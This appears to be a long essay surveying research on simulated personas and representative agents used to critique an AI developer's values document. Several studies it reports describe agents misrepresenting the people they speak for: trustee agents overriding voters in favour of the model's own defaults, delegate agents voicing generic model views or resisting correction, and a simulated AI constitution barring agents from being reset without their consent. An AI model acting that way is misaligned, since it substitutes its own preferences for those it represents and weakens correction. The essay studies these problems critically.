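Suppose a developer used this to choose between the original patient clause and a version that also explains what each option would require of the relatives. The model might list hospitals with a weight of 0.5, patients with 0.4 and family carers with 0.1. If only the carers preferred the new version, it would lose 0.1 to 0.9. Scoring this way is sensible for picking a popular message. But a developer looking for missed objections should ignore the score and read the carers' reasons, because an objection doesn't need a weight until somebody has to trade it off against something else.

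The definition of an audience is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues ask the model for audiences with influence over whether the user achieves the goal, such as the media for a company launching a phone. A developer who gave "wide adoption" as the goal of a values document might get hospitals, regulators and journalists. The daughter has no influence over adoption, so the model might never list her. The prompt would have to ask who bears the consequences, including people who never use the system. Liu and colleagues suggest letting users edit the audiences and weights, but this helps only if the user notices who is missing.

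People can leave out stakeholders as easily as models can. For *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms from AI, researchers wrote a sample list of stakeholders for loan applications and had GPT-4 propose lists for other fields. GPT-4 proposed many stakeholders, and the researchers kept four per field. For disease diagnosis, these were patients, marginalised patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution. Neither the son nor the daughter would have been on that panel to object to the patient clause.

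Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) warn in *KITA AI*, which describes a system for staging policy debates between simulated stakeholders, that later stages cannot make up for leaving a stakeholder out. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living constitutions* that real consultations have the same problem, because choosing who takes part is a value judgement made before any participation begins. If a model makes the choice, part of that judgement moves into a prompt, where fewer people will see it. A developer could at least publish the list of people it simulated, say whom it left out and why, and invite outsiders to add to the list.

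### Personas that negotiate an AI's values

In response to OpenAI's call for proposals on steering AI democratically, a forum user made an early attempt to apply personas directly to AI values. The user asked a GPT model for a long list of demographic, political and philosophical groups, and it named more than 60, including millennials, monarchists and nihilists. The user then asked it to pick the five most common and write, from each group's perspective, the best system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The model chose millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists.

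Next, the model staged negotiations between pairs of groups. The conservatives wanted the rule of law and limited government, the liberals wanted equal opportunity and democratic principles, and within four turns they agreed to include nearly everything. The millennials and the women reached a similar agreement. The model then merged the two agreements into one prompt that endorsed individual freedom, traditional values, diversity, responsible innovation and much else. The environmentalists had their own prompt but took no part in the negotiations. The final prompt included sustainability because the millennials and the women had asked for it.

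The user conceded that the model had done little more than combine everyone's ideas. The exercise failed as a way of finding objections, because no persona said that any provision would harm it. The original list included opponents and supporters of abortion rights and of gun control, who might have disagreed about how a chatbot should answer real questions, but they dropped off the list when the user asked for the most common groups. The user also asked for a prompt that both sides would find agreeable. A developer who wants objections should ask each persona separately what is wrong with the draft and not combine the answers.

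That model is now very old, but Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, found related problems in six newer model families. They staged 40 assemblies to write constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each one, a single model played all the characters, such as an Idealist, a Libertarian and a Pragmatist. Half the assemblies also had an adversary called the Hegemon. With one model family, the Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions, but across the experiment the constitutions written with and without it covered the same themes in similar proportions.

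Half the clauses from one model family concerned the agents' freedom of thought and expression, compared with only 12% from another. A panel of varied characters can therefore still reflect one model's preferences, and a developer would do better to use several models. Only 13 of the 40 assemblies included provisions about humans. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that whoever convenes such an assembly must write human accountability into the instructions.

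They still consider the assemblies useful for giving human drafters ideas. For example, one constitution barred anyone from resetting an agent to an earlier state without its consent, except as a last resort. The modest view requires only suggestions like this.

Other recent projects use simulated perspectives on public rules for AI. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an agent interviews a person or a persona about AI safety policy and then argues on their behalf in a group, while another model redrafts the policy after each round. In *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), 24 young adults read two AI bills with a model that could answer neutrally or from a perspective such as civilian or policymaker. Most preferred having the perspectives, which raised more issues in less time, though one participant felt the neutral mode left more room to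 think.

Those readers mostly asked how the bills would work in practice. One followed a question the system suggested and went on to ask what would happen to certain data after a 60-day retention period. The same kind of question would be useful for a values document, such as who decides whether a patient is able to choose. But neither project tested its method on a developer's own constitution or model specification.

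### Mistaking suggestions for evidence

One danger is that people will mistake a suggested objection for a group's real view. Giving a persona a biography makes people take it more seriously, but also makes it look like a real person giving testimony. In *Agora* (2026), which describes software for teaching people to find consensus, participants engaged seriously with opinions that came with a life story. One recognised their own circumstances in a speaker who held the opposite view. Participants who saw no individual profiles felt that something was missing. But Agora grounds its personas in the voices of real people, whereas the Empty Chair's business owners were invented. Fulay and Roy add that a poor portrayal could make listeners think less of the view it was meant to help.

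Gaikwad and colleagues respond by labelling their perspectives as analytical viewpoints and publishing the prompts behind them. Labels may not be enough, since people in the same study trusted the system's citations without opening them. The Empty Chair student who wanted only the missing points had a better idea for values documents. A developer could use personas to generate objections, then delete the names and biographies before the writers read them. The objection "The clause ignores whoever will do the nursing" is just as persuasive without a fictional daughter to voice it. If an objection is less persuasive without its character, as the eldest son's might be, the developer should ask real people about it.

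A long list of objections can also give false confidence. Hazra and colleagues' system found 82 errors and 20 missed opportunities in a single survey. The length of such a list depends partly on how many personas the developer runs, and readers can't tell from it what is missing. Real people may worry about other things. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) found in *DOCKET* that only 18–30% of models' feedback on proposed US regulations matched real comments. Several of Han and Martelaro's students felt more confident because they had "tested" their ideas against the model, although the model could not show how common or important a concern was.

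People filter the criticisms they receive. Twelve researchers who tried Hazra and colleagues' system on their own studies lowered the severity of a criticism about four times as often as they raised it, and used 58% of the criticisms in a revision. But filtering removes bad objections without adding missing ones. A developer can truthfully report which objections it considered, but has no grounds for saying it considered all the important ones.

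### Whether the persona is necessary

Personas can help a model find more good objections than it would find without them. Hazra and colleagues compared their 50 personas with a model that read the survey and looked for faults without a persona. The personas led to 49 good criticisms that the plain model missed, while the plain model found 11 that the personas missed. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 to 3, and the average quality was about the same, at 2.44 with personas and 2.31 without. Criticisms from people recruited online to try the survey averaged 1.53.

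This is encouraging for personas, but the extra criticisms might have come from a better model or additional computation. The system with personas used a newer version of Claude to write its criticisms. It also used far more computation, because 50 simulated people had answered every question first.

A developer could easily find out whether personas help with its own drafts. It would give the same model the same number of attempts with and without personas, remove anything that showed which objections came from personas, and have the writers judge which objections were new and worth acting on. If the model did as well without personas, the developer could drop them, which would also prevent anyone from mistaking an invented stakeholder for a real person.

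## The case for agents that speak for a consenting person

An invented daughter of a patient can raise a good objection to the patient clause, but there is no real person who can confirm it. On the view that a model may speak only for someone who has authorised it, a developer should start with a real daughter. A model interviews her, she agrees to let it speak for her, and she can read and correct what it says in her name. The developer can then consult her agent whenever an editor changes the wording, without taking her away from caring for her father.

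An agent that speaks for a consenting person keeps most of the scale of simulation and adds authority, which invented personas lack however accurate they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought formal representation had two dimensions, authorisation and accountability. Roughly, the first is how a representative gets the position, and the second is how people can hold the representative to it. The invented eldest son has neither. The digital representatives that Jarrett and colleagues trained on real people's writing came closer, but the experiment gave those people no way to correct the critiques.

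### What the person agrees to

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats a user who delegates to an AI agent as transferring some of her authority to it, much as a client does to a human agent. Under the law of agency, a human agent owes the client loyalty, care and obedience, and must not go beyond what the client authorised. *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds that permission should be explicit, limited to particular tasks and revocable, and that users should have logs of what the agent did. Both papers are about agents that use websites and accounts for people, but the same conditions make sense for a consultation.

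The daughter might let her agent use what she has said about her father to comment on clauses about illness and family until the developer publishes the document. Under those terms, the agent could not comment on a clause about abortion, and the developer could not use her interview to train other models. If she withdrew halfway through, the developer would have to remove her agent from any count of who objected, but could still act on any objection the agent had raised.

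She might also let the agent object on her behalf but not accept anything. A mistaken acceptance could stop the developer from looking any further, while an unneeded objection takes up a few minutes of the developer's time. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago set a stricter rule in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Their agents could argue for a person but could neither accept nor reject a proposal, and had to present any guess about the person's reaction as a guess.

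### How Habermolt works

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where people's agents discuss political, social and ethical questions for them. When they wrote, it had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. It works like this:

1. The user chats with an agent, which asks one short question at a time about what the user thinks and cares about.
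2. The agent saves what it learns in a memory, a free-text profile that it takes into every discussion.
3. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges the memory sufficient. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews the user on that topic.
4. The agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name. Its instructions are to take a clear position, leave out the other side, and admit it when the profile gives no answer.
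5. Any agent can read the other opinions and propose a joint statement if an important position is missing. All the agents rank the statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner.
6. The user can edit the memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time, and the platform recounts.
7. Once a week, the platform emails the user about something the agent did. Another model scores the agent's recent actions for the risk that they misrepresent the user, and the riskiest goes at the top of the email with a link for correcting it.

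The Habermas Machine takes about 15 minutes of each participant's time per question. A Habermolt user may spend no time on a question and may not know that the discussion took place.

To see what this convenience costs, Low and colleagues compared opinions that agents wrote from memory with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. They measured how alike the opinions in each discussion were, using cosine similarity. This treats each text as a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists:

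similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and lower scores mean the texts have less in common.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent the user ran outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

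In the most extreme case, agents in one discussion wrote 54 opinions without their users, and 36 of those opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". The agents running outside the platform probably used a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as alike. Low and colleagues suspect that the models expressed their default views instead of using the information they had about the user.

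That reading is plausible, but 33 opinions is a small sample, and people who sit through an interview on a topic may hold more distinctive views on it than people who don't. Similarity is also, as Low and colleagues acknowledge, only a rough sign of error, since people who agree with each other should have similar opinions.

Longer profiles did not help. Opinions generated from them were, if anything, slightly more like the others in the discussion (rank correlation +0.15), though the people with long profiles may have been a narrower group. A developer therefore can't count on a general interview about the daughter's life and values to reveal her view of the patient clause. The agent would have to ask her about that clause, and about each later clause that raised something new. This would take up her time, so the approach would scale less well than promised.

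The winning statements are also not very useful for reviewing a draft. Low and colleagues had two models judge ten ways of producing a statement. Habermolt's own method did best at matching the agents' opinions and profiles, but the judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A score of 2 means a statement gives a direction without saying who should do what. A developer using such a platform for review would learn more from the individual opinions.

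### Whether people correct their agents

The right to correct an agent does little good if people don't use it. Of the 91 people who submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, only 8 revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked at what their agent submitted, so a developer can't count their silence as approval.

The few corrections give some idea of what agents get wrong. Low and colleagues looked at 15 criticisms that users had made of their agents. Some users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by calling AI "supporting infrastructure" instead of "essential infrastructure". Others added a second consideration where the agent had committed them to one. One user complained, "I don't even know what this is saying", and asked for simpler language. Some of the overstatement may come from the platform's instructions, which forbid words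 such as "however". In a review of a values document, an agent with those instructions could turn a mild reservation into a flat objection.

Asking the agent for a rewrite did not always fix the problem. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. In two of the nine cases where users saved a rewrite, the user had added whole sentences by hand.

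A correction also changes only what the agent does next. If the daughter discovers that her agent has been telling developers she wants relatives to have the final say, she can fix its memory, but she has to find and edit each past comment herself, which takes longer the more her agent has done for her. Low and colleagues want the memory to consist of separate entries, each traceable to the comments it influenced. They also suggest asking users whether the agent made a mistake or the user had a change of mind, which the platform can't currently tell apart.

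### Which agents get their way

An agent can state its person's views correctly and still lose the argument for reasons unrelated to those views. Anthis and colleagues tested this in 5,947 simulated discussions, in which agents represented invented personas and divided a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and payment to people for their data. The researchers chose budgets because the personas in an earlier set of 1,000 open-ended discussions were too easily satisfied.

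They measured an agent's influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one its persona had wanted at the start:

Similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |*pᵢ* − *gᵢ*|

Here *pᵢ* is the percentage the persona wanted for priority *i*, and *gᵢ* is the percentage the group gave it. If a persona wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40, and the similarity is 80.

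Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later in the round. Stating the persona's preferred percentages also helped, and worked better than exaggerating them. Agents were equally influential whether they argued with logic and evidence or with simple emotional appeals. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least.

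These effects were large compared with the benefit of having an agent at all. When the experiment was repeated using only Google's Gemini models, a persona's preferred budget was 6.2 points closer to its own group's result than to the results of groups it had no part in. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent writing 100 words at a time would gain about 3.4 points over one writing five, more than half of what a persona gained by being represented. Going from the most cooperative setting to the least added about another 3 points.

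So if the eldest son tells his agent to be long-winded and stubborn and the daughter leaves hers on its polite default, the clause will tend to shift toward what he wants. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget, and a developer could also fix the length of messages and shuffle the speaking order. A developer that only wants objections can avoid the problem by collecting them from each agent separately.

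### How people feel about being represented

Anthis and colleagues also tried the method on 746 people in the United States. Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic, and each process ended with a budget:

- In Direct Discussion, the person joined a group chat with four AI agents playing other members of the public.
- In Pluralistic Agents, an agent asked the person three questions and then took part in the chat for them.
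- In Single AI, one model interviewed the person, read four mock interviews with personas, and wrote the budget alone.

At the end, people rated their satisfaction with the three processes at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, in that order. Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction that people lost when a single AI replaced direct discussion, and 82% of the loss in perceived fairness:

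Share recovered = (Agents − Single AI) / (Direct − Single AI)

The 68% figure is for the questionnaire that people filled in straight after each process. The agents recovered only a little over half of the gap on the final ratings out of 10, and about 40% on quick ratings during the processes. The fairness result is more robust. People answered questions including whether they had influenced the outcome and whether the process was free of bias, and their answers did not differ significantly between speaking for themselves and having an agent speak for them.

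The experiment did not include a citizens' assembly, so these numbers do not show that agents are two-thirds as good as one. In the direct discussions, each person typed among four machines and met no other human participants. One participant found it difficult to keep up with "the AI bots". A real assembly might be much more satisfying than that, or it might be worse. When the researchers asked people to imagine a discussion with other humans, they split about evenly on whether they would prefer it to having an agent.

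People's views also changed. Their preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them, a small but statistically significant difference. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) object in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that people have to take part themselves to get the benefits of deliberation, such as changing their minds and gaining empathy. But the people represented by agents here seem to have got most of the first benefit.

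But these people followed the discussion as it happened and rated it after each round, whereas a Habermolt user is usually absent. Some of the change may also have come from answering the same question twice, and there was no comparison group that did only that. A bigger change also isn't necessarily an improvement.

Most people thought their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said, but these judgements explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. One wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion", and another that their agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to taking part directly. Those agents also get more of what they argue for, so a company selling agents would have good reason to make them pushy, and discussions full of pushy agents might serve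 everybody badly.

### Present wishes or long-term interests

Suppose another agent in the discussion makes a good argument the daughter has never heard. Her agent can repeat what she said in her interview or work out what would be best for her. Political theorists have argued about the same choice for human representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a delegate as someone who follows constituents' preferences and a trustee as someone who follows their own judgement. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol (reprinted by the University of Chicago Press). He told them that their wishes should carry great weight, but a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment".

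Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, built both kinds of agent. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters and then had four models vote for them on a range of policies. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each result would be for the voter in the short and the long term, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the simpler of two versions, it combined the estimates like this:

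U(yes) = α × short(yes) + (1 − α) × long(yes)

It did the same for "no" and voted for whichever came out higher. The weight α sets how much the short term counts.

An invented example shows how this could affect the patient clause. The daughter dislikes the original wording, which supports the patient's own choice and ignores hers. The model estimates that accepting the clause would be worth 30 to her in the short term, because she would lose sleep and working hours, but 70 in the long term, because she would be glad to have respected her father's wishes. It estimates that rejecting the clause would be worth 60 in the short term and 50 in the long term. With α at 0.8, her agent rejects the clause by 58 to 38. With α at 0.2, it accepts by 62 to 52. A setting chosen by somebody at the company therefore changes the agent's decision, even though the daughter hasn't changed. The 70 is also a guess,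 and it reflects a particular view of what children owe their parents.

In the experiment, such guesses leaned towards the models' own opinions. The researchers first asked each model how it would vote with no voter in mind. On contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched this default 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee focused on the long term. Averaged across the models, the share of voters for whom the agent backed more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

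The shift was uneven. For Republican voters, agreement with the models' defaults on contested policies rose from 19% to 62%, while for Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. A trustee agent would therefore overrule lower-income and Republican voters most often, on the grounds that doing so served their interests.

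Fulay and colleagues also found that trustees had an advantage on questions where experts largely agree, such as the safety of genetically modified food. Trustees generally voted with the experts more often than delegates did. But the models' defaults already agreed with the experts on all of these questions, so the same drift towards the default would have produced this result. The experiment can't show that the trustees judged anybody's interests well, and because the voters were imaginary, there were no real interests to check. The models are also several generations old, but the two larger ones showed bigger gaps between delegate and trustee, which gives no reason to expect a smaller gap in newer models.

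A delegate is the safer choice for reviewing a values document. A developer that wants its model's own view of a clause can ask for it directly, without attributing the answer to the daughter. However, a delegate can't report its person's view of an argument that person has never considered. In that case, the agent could report what she said, add that the new argument might change her mind, and send her the question. Anthis and colleagues' agents did the first two.

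### Trusting an agent one helped to build

A person can check her agent better than anyone else, so it seems natural to let her decide whether it is good enough. Early results are encouraging even for very personal decisions. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people aged 40 and over each trained an agent to decide whether doctors should try to restart their heart in five imagined situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. The agents agreed with them on 86.7% of the decisions. Earlier research found that human proxies, who are often relatives, get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases.

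The comparison favors the agents, because participants stated their preferences at the start of each round and the agent only had to apply them. A relative may be relying on a conversation from ten years ago. Participants imagined several roles for agents, including a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. Sim and colleagues thought the most promising was an advocate that learns a person's values over time and speaks up for them in conversations about care. They don't conclude that agents should replace relatives. A patient who can no longer make decisions also can't correct her agent, so she loses that safeguard when she most needs the agent.

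*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives a stronger reason not to rely on people's own verdicts. Twelve people in the UK helped build agents to represent them on home energy, which few people have settled views on. GPT-5 drafted a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, each person corrected their description, answered three test questions, and compared the agent's answers with their own. If the answers differed too much, the researcher updated the description and ran the test again. Later, each person and their agent separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

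Ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But on the new questions, some agents matched their person's position every time and others almost never did. The agents were more alike than the people were. They never chose the neutral option, which people sometimes chose, and they tended to cite general principles where people talked about their own lives. One participant opposed a proposal because "a sick child may not be able to get warm". That participant's agent supported it and asked for "strong transparency and safeguards".

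Some agents took the opposite side from their person on a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, and all of those agents were in favour. A person looking only at her own agent would see one mistake, so only Fell, who could see all twelve, could tell that the mistakes all went in the same direction.

Fell calls this process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. The interview usually ended once the agent had given a good answer, so people left having just seen it succeed. People also tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as personal to them (the Barnum effect) and to overvalue things they helped make. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds to agree with it.

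The study is small and has no comparison group, so it can't show that helping to build the agents caused people to trust them. Fell also warns against treating the later answers as the truth about what people want, because opinions on unfamiliar subjects shift from day to day. But the gap between people's confidence and their agents' performance is wide enough that a developer should not accept "my agent represents me well" as proof that it does. It would be better to ask the daughter what is wrong with a clause before she sees her agent's objections, and then compare her answer with them.

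Fell suggests telling people where their agent has not been tested, or letting it act only on subjects where it has done well. He also proposes describing it as a well-informed adviser instead of a copy of the person, which might make people more critical of it.

Several of Fell's participants did not trust an energy supplier to provide the agent. The same worry applies when a developer reviews its values document by using its own model to interview people. The agent is meant to represent the daughter's interests, but it runs on a system that the developer trained, possibly on the document under review. Some safety researchers have called for "agent advocates" that work for one person as a lawyer does. An outside organisation could run them on another company's model, though that model would have its own defaults.

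Any such scheme also covers only the people who join it. Fell began with 112 people who had already signed up to take surveys online. Of the 72 who said they were interested, he invited 36, and 12 completed the study. A daughter who is up three times a night with her father may never reply to the invitation, in which case no agent has the authority to speak for her.

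## The case that affected people must take part themselves

If the daughter never answers the invitation, a developer can build a better model of her or make it easier for her to take part, for instance by paying for a night nurse and ringing her in the afternoon. The fourth view of simulated critics holds that only the second option counts as reviewing the document with her. People who hold this view often doubt that models are accurate, but their central claim doesn't depend on that doubt. They claim that taking part achieves things that a correct prediction cannot.

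### Consent

The philosopher John Rawls defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they had to agree on a social contract without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted that people would choose them, but asked why this should matter to people who never agreed to anything, since a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

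Dworkin gives the example of a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player wants to cancel the hand and tells the other, who is about to win, "You would have agreed to this rule before the game." Dworkin thinks the rule may well be fair, but if it is, that is the reason to apply it, and "you would have agreed" adds nothing. In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

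The daughter could be in the same position as the owner of the painting. While her father was healthy, she might have accepted the patient clause without much thought. After a year of nursing him, she knows the harm it can do. Even if a model built from an old interview were right about what she would have accepted then, the developer couldn't hold her to it now.

The reason somebody would have agreed also matters. Dworkin imagines a player who would have given in to a rule only because he badly wanted to play. Similarly, the daughter might accept a clause because she assumes the company won't listen to her. A model could predict that acceptance correctly, and the developer would mistake her resignation for approval.

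The best reply is that many rules don't need anyone's consent. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, points out that few philosophers think the duty not to harm others depends on having agreed to it. She argues that hypothetical agreement can help to justify such moral principles, even though it doesn't bind people as a promise does. If the patient clause is a moral rule about how to treat sick people, the developer may not need the daughter's consent.

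But this reply helps simulated critics less than it seems to, because the people in Stark's hypothetical agreements are idealised. Philosophers imagine them as well informed, perfectly rational or free from coercion, so that irrelevant influences don't affect their choice. A simulated critic is supposed to react as the real daughter would, however tired or misinformed she is. Her predicted acceptance therefore lacks the features that are meant to justify relying on hypothetical agreement.

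Dworkin's argument refutes any claim that affected people have accepted a draft because a model predicts they would. But it gives no reason to ignore a predicted objection, since an objection can be correct whether or not anyone has consented.

### Power

A real participant can also put pressure on the developer. The daughter can refuse to discuss the patient clause until the company explains why it left carers out of its document. She can find other carers, write a joint letter with them, and come back next year to ask what changed. A model can write the same letter, but the company doesn't have to answer it.

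Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make this argument after reviewing 16 proposals to replace human participants with language models. Thirteen were papers and three were commercial products, in fields that included psychology, market research and AI development. The researchers started from seven prominent proposals and followed citations to find the rest, so the sample isn't exhaustive. They recorded the benefits that each proposal promised:

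| Promised benefit | Proposals, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Faster or larger-scale work | 14 |
| Lower costs | 8 |
| More demographic diversity | 8 |
| Protecting participants from harm | 6 |

Ten of the proposals were broadly in favour of replacement, and one was broadly against it. The list includes the 2022 paper that introduced Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, because the method replaces some human judgements with a model's. The paper fits the category only loosely, since the model compared answers with a text and wasn't playing the part of a person.

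Agnew and colleagues first describe practical obstacles to replacing human participants with language models. The models make things up, keep the attitudes of the period they were trained in, represent minority opinions badly, and can't supply evidence such as facial expressions or reaction times. But the researchers accept that better models might overcome all of this. They base their case on representation, inclusion and understanding, three values that they think replacement violates however good the models get.

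For Hanna Pitkin, representatives must serve the interests of the people they represent and be responsive to those people. A model is responsive in this sense only if the people it represents have a way to correct it, and none of the proposals gave them one.

The idea of inclusion behind this case comes from Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that participation in public planning should transfer power to people who lack it. Even someone who only labels data for a company can withhold the data, drop out, complain or resist. A participant who sees something unethical can tell a regulator or a journalist. When a model replaces that person, some of these powers pass to the developer and others disappear.

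Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, think that even real people have too little power when they sit on a panel as individuals. They want public bodies to deal with organised groups such as trade unions, political parties and social movements, which can continue a conflict after the meeting ends. For the patient clause, this would mean negotiating with a carers' association instead of sampling carers.

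Most consultations give participants none of these powers. OpenAI, for example, never asked the people in its survey whether the final amendments reflected what they had meant. A developer could argue that a simulation therefore takes nothing away from participants, but their lack of power is a better argument for giving them more of it than for replacing them. Even a participant with no formal power knows what the company asked and what she answered, and can tell other people.

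The third value, understanding, is less persuasive here. Agnew and colleagues imagine a researcher asking people to rate website designs when an alien walks into the laboratory and presses "two". The researcher can't count this as a preference, because she doesn't know what, if anything, the alien meant. She can interpret human answers because she can imagine herself in the other person's place. This is a good reason not to add a model's ratings to a survey. But if the alien typed "The clause ignores whoever will do the nursing", the writers could reread the clause and see that the criticism was right.

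### Speaking for other people

People often speak for groups that never elected them. Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, calls such people informal political representatives, and her examples include Martin Luther King Jr., Greta Thunberg and a neighbour at a city council meeting. On her account, an audience makes somebody a representative by treating them as one. Booker T. Washington became a representative in this way when a state governor, President Theodore Roosevelt and others treated him as a spokesman for Black Americans.

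Salkin writes about people, but the same thing could happen with a persona. If a simulated eldest son objects to a clause and the minutes of the drafting meeting record that "families object to this clause", the developer has made him a spokesman for families, however he was labelled on the screen.

She proposes a test for when an audience may do this. It must be reasonable to believe that the speaker knows enough, and the speaker must be willing. The group must have authorised the speaker, or be one that would. The audience must also have answered any standing reason against treating this speaker as a representative. An invented son fails the test unless somebody has checked his supposed knowledge against real families, and it is unclear what it would mean for him to be willing.

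Even a well-informed spokesperson needs the group's authorisation to make concessions for it. The simulated son can therefore suggest that the patient clause turns relatives into opponents, but he can't accept a compromise on families' behalf. If a developer has its personas negotiate until they agree, they have no authority to make that agreement for the groups they simulate.

The risk is greater when the group has little power. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote her observation that privileged people who have done so have in many cases increased the oppression of the group they spoke for.

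*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) connects personas to earlier disability research in which some researchers blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind ones. Someone who has just put on a blindfold lacks the skills that a person develops over years of blindness, so such a study can exaggerate some difficulties and miss others. The paper also reports that personas can sound more like outsiders describing a group than like its members, which would repeat the mistake of the blindfold studies.

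Oleart and Palomo Hernández describe a 2023 European Citizens' Panel on learning mobility, which one of them observed. The organisers used the image generator DALL-E to give realistic faces to personas of the people the policy was for. Several of the personas were women of colour. The pictures were meant to help participants empathise with these women, but they also made it easier to overlook that hardly any women of colour were on the panel.

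The rule that people should speak only for themselves also has problems. According to the MIT notes, Alcoff argues that groups have no clear boundaries, and that someone who never speaks for others may be neglecting a duty to oppose their oppression. The Clayman Institute reports Salkin's worry that demanding representatives from within a group can assume its members all share one identity, and can leave marginalised people with all the work of explaining themselves. In Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), the philosopher similarly argues that the habit of "passing the mic" to marginalised people turns them into caricatures.

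These mistakes can happen with a real panel too. If it includes one carer, the writers may assume that other carers share her opinion. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others keep treating as spokespersons despite their repeated protests.

Salkin also allows outsiders to speak for a group, for example when an institution excludes the group's members, or when speaking would burden them too much or expose them to serious harm. An immigrant without legal status might prefer not to join a company's panel on how its model should answer questions about deportation. This is the strongest case for using a simulated critic from a marginalised group. But Salkin expects such representatives to consult the people they speak for, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate dissent. A persona can't do these things, so the developer would have to do them itself, through an organisation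 the immigrants trust.

### Changing one's mind and accepting defeat

People also form their opinions partly by taking part. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people the same facts about a plan to redesign a street. Half read text with pictures, and the other half watched a narrated 360-degree video. The video group remembered more, gave more positive feedback, and more often mentioned the people who would benefit when discussing the plan with an AI system. So a model may not have a single reaction to the patient clause to predict, because the daughter's reaction would depend on how somebody explained the clause to her.

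Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, take the argument further. They reviewed projects that use language models to summarise public comments, combine opinions, represent individual voters or run discussions. They judged these projects by six things that democracy is supposed to provide:

- equality, because everyone has an equal right to contribute
- authorisation of the people who hold power, and control over them
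- participation, as a part of a good life
- conciliation between people with competing interests
- transformation of people's views through dealing with each other
- collective intelligence, which comes from pooling what different people know

Lazar and Manuali set aside doubts about the accuracy of models that represent voters and assume the models work well. They concede that such a model might follow a voter's preferences more faithfully than a politician does. But most of the projects took people's preferences from an initial survey and treated them as fixed. Developers could solve that problem by asking people for updates, though they couldn't replace what people gain from facing an opponent, seeing the matter from that person's side and adjusting their own view. Lazar and Manuali think this is valuable in itself, as well as useful for reaching better decisions.

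Lazar and Manuali argue for keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions mostly because of how those decisions affect the people who lose. Somebody who loses a majority vote can see how she lost, which gives her a reason to accept the result. If a language model produces the decision, she can't inspect how the model reached it, reproduce it, or rule out manipulation. Lazar and Manuali conclude that a procedure for settling competing interests must be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and that language models don't qualify. They would rather use the models in the informal public sphere, where people inform themselves and argue, and where models could help people find information, translate it, or moderate online discussions.

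People may not need to speak to change their minds. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, people changed their views almost as much when they watched an agent speak for them as when they spoke themselves.

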